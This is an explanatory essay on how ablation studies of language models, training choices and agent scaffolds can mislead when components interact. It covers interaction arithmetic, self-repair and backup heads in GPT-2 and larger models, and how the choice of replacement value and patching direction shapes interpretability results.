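# When one-part-at-a-time experiments mislead about AI systems whose parts interact

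## What can go wrong when a system is tested one part at a time?

In an ablation, researchers remove or neutralise one component of a system, run the system again and measure what changes. The word comes from biology, where it means cutting away tissue. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought it into computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He was addressing the problem that engineers cannot tell from a system's overall performance how much each component contributes, even though they know what they have built into it.

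Almost any new method raises the same problem, because new methods tend to combine several changes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a new neural architecture is combined with a custom training objective and a data augmentation scheme. The combination beats a baseline, and readers want to know which part produced the gain. If most of it comes from careful tuning of the old method, the new idea adds little, and an ablation should show that.

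If performance drops when a component is removed, people usually conclude that the component matters. If performance does not drop, they conclude that the component does not matter, and that an engineer can delete it and a scientist can leave it out of an explanation. Both conclusions assume that a component has much the same effect whatever else is in the system. Krishnamachari warns that even a clean ablation does not establish that the components are independent.

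Researchers run ablations on three kinds of AI system. In a trained language model, the components are pieces of the network, such as single neurons or attention heads (units that carry information from one position in a text to another). Nobody assigned these pieces their functions. Researchers set a piece's output to zero or to its average over many texts, the two usual methods according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), and judge its importance by how much worse the model performs. In model training, the components are choices about how to train the model, such as a data source or a change to the architecture, and each test requires a training run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, a small open model. Ablations and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The third kind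 of system is an agent, a model inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, studies five common scaffold modules: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt that asks the model to evaluate its own last step). Liu finds that earlier work on agents tested modules one at a time at best.

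### Two parts, four scores

A one-at-a-time experiment can either remove one component from the full system and measure the loss (a leave-one-out test) or add one component to a bare baseline and measure the gain (an add-one-in test). Suppose an agent answers factual questions, and its developers can give it web search (A), an offline encyclopedia (B), or both.

| Components present | Score |
|---|---|
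| Neither | 20 |
| A only | 50 |
| B only | 50 |
| A and B | 50 |

Each component is worth 30 points by the add-one-in test, for a total of 60, although the two together raise the score by only 30. Each is worth nothing by the leave-one-out test, so a developer who acted on both leave-one-out results at once would delete both components and lose 30 points. Many papers use a cumulative version of add-one-in, where components are added one after another. In this example, whichever component is added first gets all 30 points and the other gets none.

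No measurement here is wrong, and a larger benchmark or more repetitions would not help. Add-one-in measures the effect of A when B is absent; leave-one-out measures the effect of A when B is present. These are different quantities, and the difference between them is the interaction:

y(AB) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither) = 50 − 50 − 50 + 20 = −30

Here y is the score with the listed components present. The same four terms can be grouped as [y(AB) − y(B)] − [y(A) − y(neither)]. This is A's leave-one-out result minus its add-one-in result, or 0 − 30. Grouping the terms by B instead gives the same number, so the interaction is a property of the pair. Epidemiologists use the same expression for the joint effect of two exposures. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) call a positive value super-additive and a negative one sub-additive.

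When two components each help, a negative interaction means they are redundant, giving less together than the sum of their separate effects. A positive interaction means they are synergistic, giving more. Sugar and stirring are synergistic in a cup of coffee, since neither alone sweetens it much. If a system scores 20 with neither component, 20 with either one alone, and 50 with both, the interaction is +30 and the results of the two tests are reversed. Add-one-in shows no benefit from either component, while leave-one-out shows that each is worth 30 points. The sign of the interaction does not identify its cause, since two modules that do the same job and two that interfere with each other can each produce −30.

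When a system has more than two components, the gap between A's two test results combines every interaction that A takes part in, including those among three or more components. A large gap shows that A interacts with other components, but a gap of zero doesn't rule this out, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. To separate the interactions, a researcher has to test combinations of components, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each added component.

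Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested six neurons this way in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and found something very close to the example. After the article "an", the six neurons push the model toward words that begin with a vowel. The researchers switched off the other neurons of the same type in the six layers involved, except four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and ran all 64 on/off combinations of the six on 100 prompts. They measured KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model's predictions match the original's and grows as the predictions differ more.

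| Neurons kept, out of the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the strongest, in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The layer-14 neuron on its own achieves 3.88 of the possible 4.50 points of improvement, or 86 percent. Yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference, and neither does removing any one of the other five neurons. The improvement shrinks noticeably only when neurons are removed together. Removing the layer-14 neuron and a partner in layer 5 reduces it by 0.65 points, and removing a third neuron, in layer 12, brings the total reduction to 2.20.

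These figures come from a model with much of six layers switched off, and from prompts chosen because the group passes the team's tests on them. The group also matters in the otherwise intact model, where removing all six of its members gave a median divergence of 4.99 on a random sample of prompts ending in "an". Not every group behaves this way. In another group that Shilov and colleagues examined, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so a leave-one-out test would have found that neuron immediately.

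### When a helpful part becomes harmful

Redundancy can reduce a component's effect to zero, and a stronger negative interaction can reverse it. If a is the effect of A when B is absent and I is the interaction, then A's effect when B is present is a + I. The effect reverses only if I has the opposite sign to a and is larger in size. In the search-and-encyclopedia example, a is +30 and I is −30, so A's effect is zero when B is present.

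If the scores were instead 20 with neither component, 60 with A alone, 40 with B alone and 50 with both, the interaction would still be −30. Adding B would reduce A's effect from +40 to +10, but adding A would change B's effect from +20 to −10. The same interaction would reverse only the weaker component's effect. Small effects are therefore the ones at risk of reversal, and many ablation tables consist of small effects. Reversal is also worse than redundancy, because keeping a redundant component wastes some effort, whereas keeping a reversed one makes the system worse.

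Neurologists have seen the same problem in brains. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes the Sprague effect, in which a first lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere partly or wholly restores it. Software engineers have studied the problem since the early 1990s as "feature interaction". The standard example is call forwarding and call waiting, two telephone features that were developed separately and compete over the same call when the line is busy. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) applies the idea to systems built from several machine-learned models. One of its examples is an image-captioning program that gave a worse caption after researchers corrected the output of its object detector.

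### Additive on which scale?

Whether two effects add up depends on the units. Suppose a system makes errors on 40 percent of tasks, and each of two components halves the error rate, to 20 percent with either one and 10 percent with both. The first component added cuts the error rate by 20 percentage points, and the second cuts it by 10. The formula gives 10 − 20 − 20 + 40 = +10, which indicates redundancy because lower is better here. Yet each component halves the error rate whether or not the other is present. Effects that multiply like this add up only in logarithms, so the interaction is zero when calculated from the logarithms of the error rates.

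VanderWeele and Knol use lung cancer data to show that two factors can reinforce each other when effects are measured as differences but not when they are measured as ratios. The risk was 0.11 percent for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.50 percent with both. Adding the separate effects gives a joint risk 2.99 percentage points below the observed one, which indicates a clear synergy. Multiplying the separate risk ratios gives a joint risk about 52 times the baseline, but the observed risk is only about 41 times the baseline. If both factors have any effect, the absence of an interaction on one scale guarantees an interaction on the other. A claim that two improvements are redundant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

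VanderWeele and Knol recommend always looking at differences when making decisions. They imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in one group of patients and from 4 to 10 percent in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Differences matter for the same reason to a developer who cares about the number of tasks solved.

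Some interactions remain under every reasonable choice of scale. If a rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, an improvement stays an improvement, so the rescaling cannot remove a sign reversal. It cannot remove the interaction in the search-and-encyclopedia case either, because the scores of 50 stay equal and the score of 20 stays lower.

Testing one part at a time can miss an effect entirely if the measure is too coarse. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about images when the picture conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, the effect is spread over 21 attention heads. Of the answers that flipped when all 21 were removed, 85.5 percent would not flip if only one head were removed, whichever head it was. In a smaller model, PaliGemma 3B, the share was 35.3 percent. If we record only whether the answer flipped, most single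 heads in Qwen-VL therefore seem to do nothing on most of these questions. But removing a single head did change the model's margin of preference between answers, by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

### Three kinds of wrong conclusion

The most familiar mistake is to miss a component's importance. One form of redundancy in language models is self-repair, in which later parts of the network change their output after an ablation so that the behaviour partly survives. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. The losses from removing eleven attention heads one at a time sum to 0.67. Removing all eleven together causes a loss of 1.30, so adding up the single results would capture only about half of the group's importance.

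An ablation can also detect a real effect and still lead to a false description of what the component does. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, list this misattribution and underestimated importance as the two ways self-repair undermines the method. For example, Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, then removed its neurons and connections, singly and in combination. The single connection whose removal hurt performance most was a loop from one neuron back to itself. Yet removing that entire neuron, with all eleven of its connections including the loop, had little effect. The loop is essential only while the rest of the neuron is in place, but someone who saw only the first result would call it essential to playing the game.

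The same neuron ranked first when Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged its contribution over many combinations of removals, and they conclude that one-at-a-time lesions gave biased results. This assumes that the average is the right thing to measure, which a researcher interested only in the intact network could dispute. The network also played poorly, scoring 337, compared with 1,652 for an average person and 148 for random moves. But the contradiction between the loop and its neuron doesn't depend on the average or on that assumption, because two correct ablations suggest opposite accounts of the same part of the network.

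A result can also be right in the setting where it was obtained and wrong elsewhere. A one-at-a-time experiment fixes the model and the task as well as the other components, and the component under test can interact with either the model or the task. Liu added reflection to agents that already had tools, on questions whose answers require several facts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score fell by 0.072, from 0.284 to 0.212. With the 70-billion-parameter version, it rose by 0.072, from 0.369 to 0.441. The interaction between reflection and the choice of model is therefore +0.144, which is twice the size of the effect on the small model and opposite in sign. Over ten repetitions, the loss on the small model shrank to 0.040 but remained statistically significant. The gain on the large model comes from a single run, and Liu cautions that the two models differ in more than size.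 The effect also varied with the task. In one run of 100 school mathematics problems, reflection raised the same small model's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33.

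## How do language models make up for a removed component?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output to it. An attention head "attends" to the positions it draws information from. MLP layers, each made of thousands of neurons, work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

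Since the components' outputs are added together, researchers can calculate how much any one component contributes directly to a logit, which is called its direct effect. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it run on the altered stream. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If later components do not react to its removal, the logit falls by 0.5. It could fall further if later components need the head's output for their own work. In self-repair, it falls by less. If it falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

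### Backup heads

The first known case came from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads form a circuit, a set of components that together produce this behaviour. Earlier heads in the circuit pass information about the repeated name, "John", to the end of the sentence. There, three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

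When Wang and colleagues removed the name-movers, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name. Eight of these are known as backup name-movers. The team also proposed a test called completeness, which requires that an ablation affect a circuit in the same way as it affects the whole model. An account that includes the name-movers but leaves out the backups can describe the intact model well and still fail this test.

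In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing all eleven heads together (the three name-movers and eight backups) lowered the logit margin by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each head alone. The margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averages 2.57 in the intact model, and a margin of that size makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable as "John".

| Heads removed | Sum of the single losses | Loss when removed together |
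|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If we treat the name-movers as one part and the backups as another, the margin is 2.57 with both, 2.27 with only the name-movers, 2.29 with only the backups and 1.27 with neither. The interaction is 2.57 − 2.27 − 2.29 + 1.27 = −0.72, so the two groups are redundant. The name-movers add 0.28 to the margin when the backups are present and 1.00 when the backups are absent.

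The effects of removing the three name-movers, though, look almost perfectly additive. A careful researcher who knew only about these heads and tested them in pairs would find almost no interaction, and would probably trust the single removals. The backups respond to every removal, and respond more as more name-movers are removed. The average loss from removing one backup rises from 0.046 with all three name-movers in place to 0.102 with none. This makes each name-mover look unimportant while keeping their effects nearly additive. The interaction appears only when a test combines heads from both groups, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads.

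The three name-movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28, so the ablation score understates their direct contribution. The backups make up about 1.1 of the difference, as their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The other 133 heads, which on balance lowered the margin while the name-movers were present, make up about 1.2 by going from −0.77 to +0.39. At least half of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the list of backups, and much of it may have come from heads that stopped lowering the margin.

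### Whole layers, and a model without dropout

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ran into the same problem while trying to automate ablation studies at Google DeepMind. Their model had 7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as GPT-2 small. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured the direct effect of every layer on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured the direct effects of all later layers again. If a later layer's direct effect had changed, that layer was reacting to the removal.

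In their worked examples, removing an important attention layer caused a slightly later attention layer to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less once the layer that promoted this answer was gone. The team named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off, but conceded that the comparison is loose because the removal still does some harm on average.

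In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. They were also very regular on average. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the removed layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the downstream response. But almost all of the response at that depth came from MLP layers whose own effect had weakened, so the idea that one head strengthens to replace another fits the earlier layers better.

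McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. Ranking components by ablation is therefore least accurate for the ones researchers most want to find. They still see some hope for automated ablation, because compensation is usually incomplete and leaves a weaker signal.

The experiment also showed that self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Wang's team had suspected that dropout led to the backups, but the DeepMind model was trained without it. Dropout may still contribute in models trained with it. Other causes are harder to identify, because no layer ever goes missing in normal use, so parameters used for backups seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident,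 which would favor networks that can compensate.

### Heads that stop suppressing

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, described in detail how a component can make up for a loss by doing less. They studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared in the text. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". To check this description, the team removed everything else the head does, and what remained accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

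In the IOI task, the correct answer is a word that has already appeared, so the head suppresses it. The name-movers promote "Mary", which causes the head to attend to "Mary" and push its logit part of the way back down. Removing the name-movers leaves a much weaker prediction to suppress, so the head suppresses "Mary" less, and the logit of "Mary" falls by less than the name-movers had directly contributed. This head and another suppressing head, head 10 in layer 11, together account for 39 percent of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured across all later heads.

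Backup heads also help preserve the model's answer when the name-mover heads are removed. While the name-movers are active, the suppressing heads attend more to the name and lower its logit, whereas the backup heads attend less to the name than they otherwise would. After the removal, the suppressing heads lower the name's logit less and the backup heads raise it more. Only the backup heads take over the name-movers' work, so an engineer who saw the margin hold up would be wrong to attribute all of the recovery to a second route to the answer. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that this kind of opposition is a permanent feature of the intact model.

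The suppressors are more fully explained than the backups. When the team removed the part of the name-movers' signal that directly encodes the predicted name, most of the backups behaved much as before, so they must be responding to something else. Suppressors can also compensate for one another. If head 7 in layer 10 is missing, the word it would have pushed down is still a strong prediction at layer 11, and the suppressor there pushes it down harder. Ablation can therefore understate the role of a head that opposes an answer, just as it does for a head that promotes one.

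### Single heads on ordinary text

All of this evidence came from prompts that researchers chose to exercise one ability. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They removed attention heads one at a time in several families of models, using up to a million tokens per model. Most heads matter for only a few tokens, so for each head they focused on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every family and at every size they tried, the models compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but rarely completely.

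Self-repair was also very uneven. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the repair after removing a given head could be far smaller than the head's direct effect on one token and larger than it on another. When the repair was larger, removing a useful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relation between the direct effect on a token and the damage from removal. If self-repair always restored 70 percent of the loss, researchers could correct for it by multiplying each ablation score by a constant, but this unevenness rules that out. The regularity that McGrath's team found for whole layers, on one kind of prompt, does not carry over to single heads on mixed text.

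Part of the repair comes from normalization, which most analyses ignore. Before the model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. A head that raises the correct token's logit usually points in the same direction as much of the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which increases the contribution of everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head increases the other contributions by 2 percent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

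On average, this rescaling made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda caution that this figure is rough, because they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100 percent to keep extreme cases from dominating the average. Even so, a sizeable share of the "repair" seems to be a by-product of arithmetic. They had at first assumed that models were repairing themselves purposefully, but came to suspect that more of the effect would have similarly mundane explanations.

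They traced another share of the repair to individual neurons in the MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. On over 40 percent of the tokens examined for one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect, in a layer of 11,008 neurons. But which neurons contribute most varies from token to token. For a head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of tokens. A researcher therefore cannot simply find the repairing neurons once and switch them off in every later test.

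Rushing and Nanda also tentatively explain why backups exist. Perhaps the stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer improves where it can. Several heads could then be able to do the same job, and once the earliest had done it, the others would have nothing to add. The IOI backups fit this idea. They move names in ordinary text even when nobody has removed anything, and they do so in the IOI task if researchers feed them the stream that the name-movers normally receive. However, some jobs seem to belong to particular heads, and Rushing and Nanda list several that do not fit the idea.

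Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will interfere with finding circuits. They argue that circuit analysis only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would still be included even if they lost a good part of their measured effect. That seems reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is partial, but less so for the IOI task. There, the name-movers contribute 2.52 directly, while the effects of removing them one at a time add up to 0.30, about an eighth as much. They acknowledge that repair can be complete on some narrow sets of prompts, and researchers normally use narrow sets of prompts to find circuits.

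### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put the separate mechanisms into one account. They used the IOI task and removed the heads that copy the correct name from the text. The loss at the output is then

loss = direct effect removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, removing the ten strongest copying heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response (here, the net change in all the remaining heads and MLP layers), and the remaining 0.14 from normalisation (the rescaling effect). Suppression's share, a third, is close to the 39 percent in GPT-2 small, although the GPT-2 small figure counted only heads.

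The team then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads would do more damage in some models than in others, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, repair added back about 0.55 logits, leaving performance slightly better than before the removal. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, still lost about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. The OPT family of models showed the same trend.

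Much of the difference comes from suppression. Suppressing heads take about 1.1 logits off the correct answer in the intact 410-million model and 0.2 in the 12-billion model, so the smaller model has more suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favour the answer too strongly in the middle layers and correct this later, while large models reach their final margin more directly. The margin rises above its final value and then falls in the four smaller models, whereas it peaks at the output in the two largest. This is consistent with their explanation, but they observed the pattern without manipulating it.

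If the trend holds elsewhere, GPT-2 small is a misleading test case, even though researchers use it most often, because ablation scores are least reliable in models like it. I would be cautious about this conclusion, since the trend concerns only one task and one type of head. Size is also clearly not the only factor, because McGrath's team found 70 percent compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model when they removed whole layers and tested factual recall.

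Repair can also happen when a component is damaged but not removed. In the 410-million-parameter model, the team left ten copying heads running but stored their weights at much lower precision, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Engineers compress models in a similar way to save memory, so a compression test on a small model could make damage look harmless when the same damage would harm a large one.

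### How often do removals fail to add up?

Many components do behave additively. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed random sets of eleven heads from GPT-2 small, the loss from removing a set together was close to the sum of the losses from removing each head alone. Rushing and Nanda also mention an anecdotal impression that induction heads do not seem to be subject to self-repair. These heads continue repeated sequences by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it.

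Wang (2026) presents evidence that complicates the last point in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Wang used the weights of GPT-2 small, without running the model on any text, to calculate how closely each head's output matches what later heads read, and grouped the heads into communities on that basis. One community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads. Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again, and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Removing the whole community reduced that advantage by 94.7 percent, while removing only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8 percent. Removing random sets of 30 heads, spread over the same layers as the community, reduced it by a median of 1.9 percent.

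The experiment shows that a list of the five most obvious heads leaves out a third of the behaviour. Wang also concludes that the other 25 heads hold redundant machinery, because they are nearly inert one at a time. They may well do so, but these numbers don't establish it. The gap between 60.8 and 94.7 percent is 33.9 points, or about 1.4 points for each of the 25 heads. Heads that each contributed 1.4 points without interacting would also look nearly inert one at a time. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the sum of the single losses with the joint loss, as in the IOI table.

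The most lopsided count comes from Geneformer, a model with the same basic architecture as language models but trained on data about gene activity in single cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied features, which are patterns of activity that a second network had extracted from the model's residual stream. Kendiukhov took eight groups of three features, removed them one at a time, in pairs and all together, and measured how far each removal shifted features in a later layer. Of 5,000 joint effects, 94.1 percent were smaller than the sum of the single effects, 5.8 percent were about equal to it and 0.14 percent were larger. On average, removing a pair had about 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each feature alone, and removing all three had about 0.59 times.

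Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but the interaction has the opposite sign from the one the IOI backups produce. In Geneformer, the single removals had already done most of the damage, and removing a third feature after the first two often changed almost nothing. The interaction is positive, as with sugar and stirring, which makes it synergy, but it could also mean only that the earlier removals left little for the later ones to damage. Either way, a leave-one-out test would overstate the features' combined effect, whereas in the IOI circuit it understates it. The 5,000 effects also come from eight groups, seven of them made up of features from a single biological process, so the 94 percent figure can't be used to estimate how common such interactions are across the model.

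Language models can recover from damaged text as well as from damaged components. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions put to five models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and studied what happened inside the models when the answers stayed correct. They regard this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it, which seems right, because when only the question is damaged, every component still works but has poorer information to work with. After an ablation, the later layers may instead receive a stream that no text could have produced, even though the question is intact.

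The two could still share some mechanisms. Garg and Beck also trained small models, consisting only of attention layers, on undamaged number sequences. The models could still handle missing or altered numbers, which they had not seen in training. When the researchers removed half, three quarters or all of the heads in one layer at a time, this ability stayed largely intact on average across the layers. They infer that it does not depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. But this test is itself an ablation, so it would give the same result if one layer did hold specialised heads and the other layers made up for their loss.

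## How much of the result comes from the way a part is removed?

Later components of a model use the numbers that an attention head outputs, so a researcher who ablates the head has to replace those numbers with others. The choice of replacement affects how important the head appears to be, and sometimes which heads are included in the circuit.

### What to put in the gap

The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. If the output stays close to some large value on every text, later components may rely on that value as a constant, and zero removes the constant along with whatever the head computes about the particular text. Using the head's average output keeps the constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that an average removes only the information that varies across the texts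 averaged. If those texts are all IOI prompts, the average can still convey that a name should come next, and a component that supplies only this information will seem to do nothing.

Researchers can also replace the component's output with its output from a run on a different prompt, which is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Inserting outputs from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while inserting outputs from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that track the language. But patching misses components that do the same thing in both runs, even essential ones. For example, if the two prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that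 respond differently to the two people, but not those that register that the answer should be a country.

Replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). Deletion removes information that the component was supplying, while spoofing inserts false information. If the new output comes from a prompt about Paris, for example, later layers may treat the current text as if it were about Paris, or they may receive a contradictory mixture that never came up in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributes. To isolate it, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant that does the least damage on average. They find this constant by starting from the component's mean output and adjusting it step by step, much as training adjusts a model's weights.

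No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. If a researcher draws the replacement at random, the expected damage is an average over the possible constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Neither zero nor the best constant carries any information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zero must come from spoofing.

| Replacement | What the test measures |
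|---|---|
| Zero | Loss of everything the component outputs, plus harm from an unusual value |
| Average over a set of texts | Loss of what varies across those texts, plus some spoofing |
| Output from a random prompt | Loss of information about the actual prompt, plus harm from false information |
| Output from a matched prompt | Loss of what differs between the two prompts |
| Best constant | The least possible loss when the component knows nothing about the prompt |

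On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, replacing the median component's output with the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0 percent as much as using its mean, and 17.7 percent as much as using its output from a random prompt. So for a typical component on this task, most of the damage from the usual ablations is a by-product of the replacement. The choice of replacement also changes how components rank in importance. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from matched prompts and found correlations of 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the mean and 0.907 for the best constant. Matched prompts are not a perfect standard, since they can leak information about the original prompt, but the ranking from zero is clearly the furthest from theirs.

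Using the best constant does not correct for self-repair. It gives backup heads the most favourable conditions for taking over, so a component with a good backup may look even less important than it does under zero ablation. In an ordinary ablation score, spoofing overstates a component's importance and self-repair understates it, each by an unknown amount.

### One circuit, many scores

To check a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness. For the IOI circuit, faithfulness is the margin between the right and wrong names with only the circuit working, as a percentage of the full model's margin.

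Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any such score. Researchers must decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what replacement to use, and at which positions in the text to use it. They must also decide whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Among the seven earlier studies they compared, no two made the same six choices.

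Even small differences in how a part is removed can change the result. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes this for only one later component. Miller and colleagues tried small, reasonable-looking variations of this kind on the IOI circuit and two others, and the faithfulness scores often changed significantly. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation. They ask researchers to be clearer about what they are claiming, but don't recommend one correct method.

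The replacement also affects which circuit a search finds. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. It starts at the model's output and works backwards, testing one connection at a time. If replacing what passes through a connection barely changes the model's predictions, ACDC permanently deletes that connection. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

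Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on two tiny models that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros as the replacement, but did poorly with outputs from other prompts. Outputs from other prompts worked better on a task of predicting variable names in the documentation of Python functions, so neither replacement is a safe default. They gave a circuit of 98 connections with a KL divergence of 0.67 from the full model, while zeros gave a circuit of 177 connections with a divergence of 3.35. On average, the circuit found with zeros gave a wrong variable name a higher score than the right one.

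### Breaking a working run or repairing a broken one

Patching can go in either direction. In noising, a researcher runs the model on the normal prompt, inserts one component's output from a corrupted prompt and checks whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, inserts one component's output from the normal prompt and checks whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and illustrate this with two tiny circuits in which a component C reads from A and B and passes its result to the output.

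Suppose A and B feed into C, and each outputs 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In an AND circuit, C outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Noising A gives 0 AND 1, which is 0, so the behaviour breaks. Denoising A gives 1 AND 0, which is also 0, so the behaviour does not return. In an OR circuit, C outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Noising A gives 0 OR 1, which is still 1, so A looks irrelevant. Denoising A gives 1 OR 0, which is 1, so the behaviour returns. B gives the same results as A. In both circuits, noising C breaks the behaviour and denoising C restores it.

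| Circuit | Found by noising | Found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C only |
| C = A OR B | C only | A, B and C |

Noising A is a leave-one-out test and denoising A is an add-one-in test, so they disagree in the same way as in the example of the search tool and the encyclopedia. The interaction formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 (synergy) for the AND circuit and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 (redundancy) for the OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND circuits where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR circuits where heads work in parallel, as a name-mover and its backup do.

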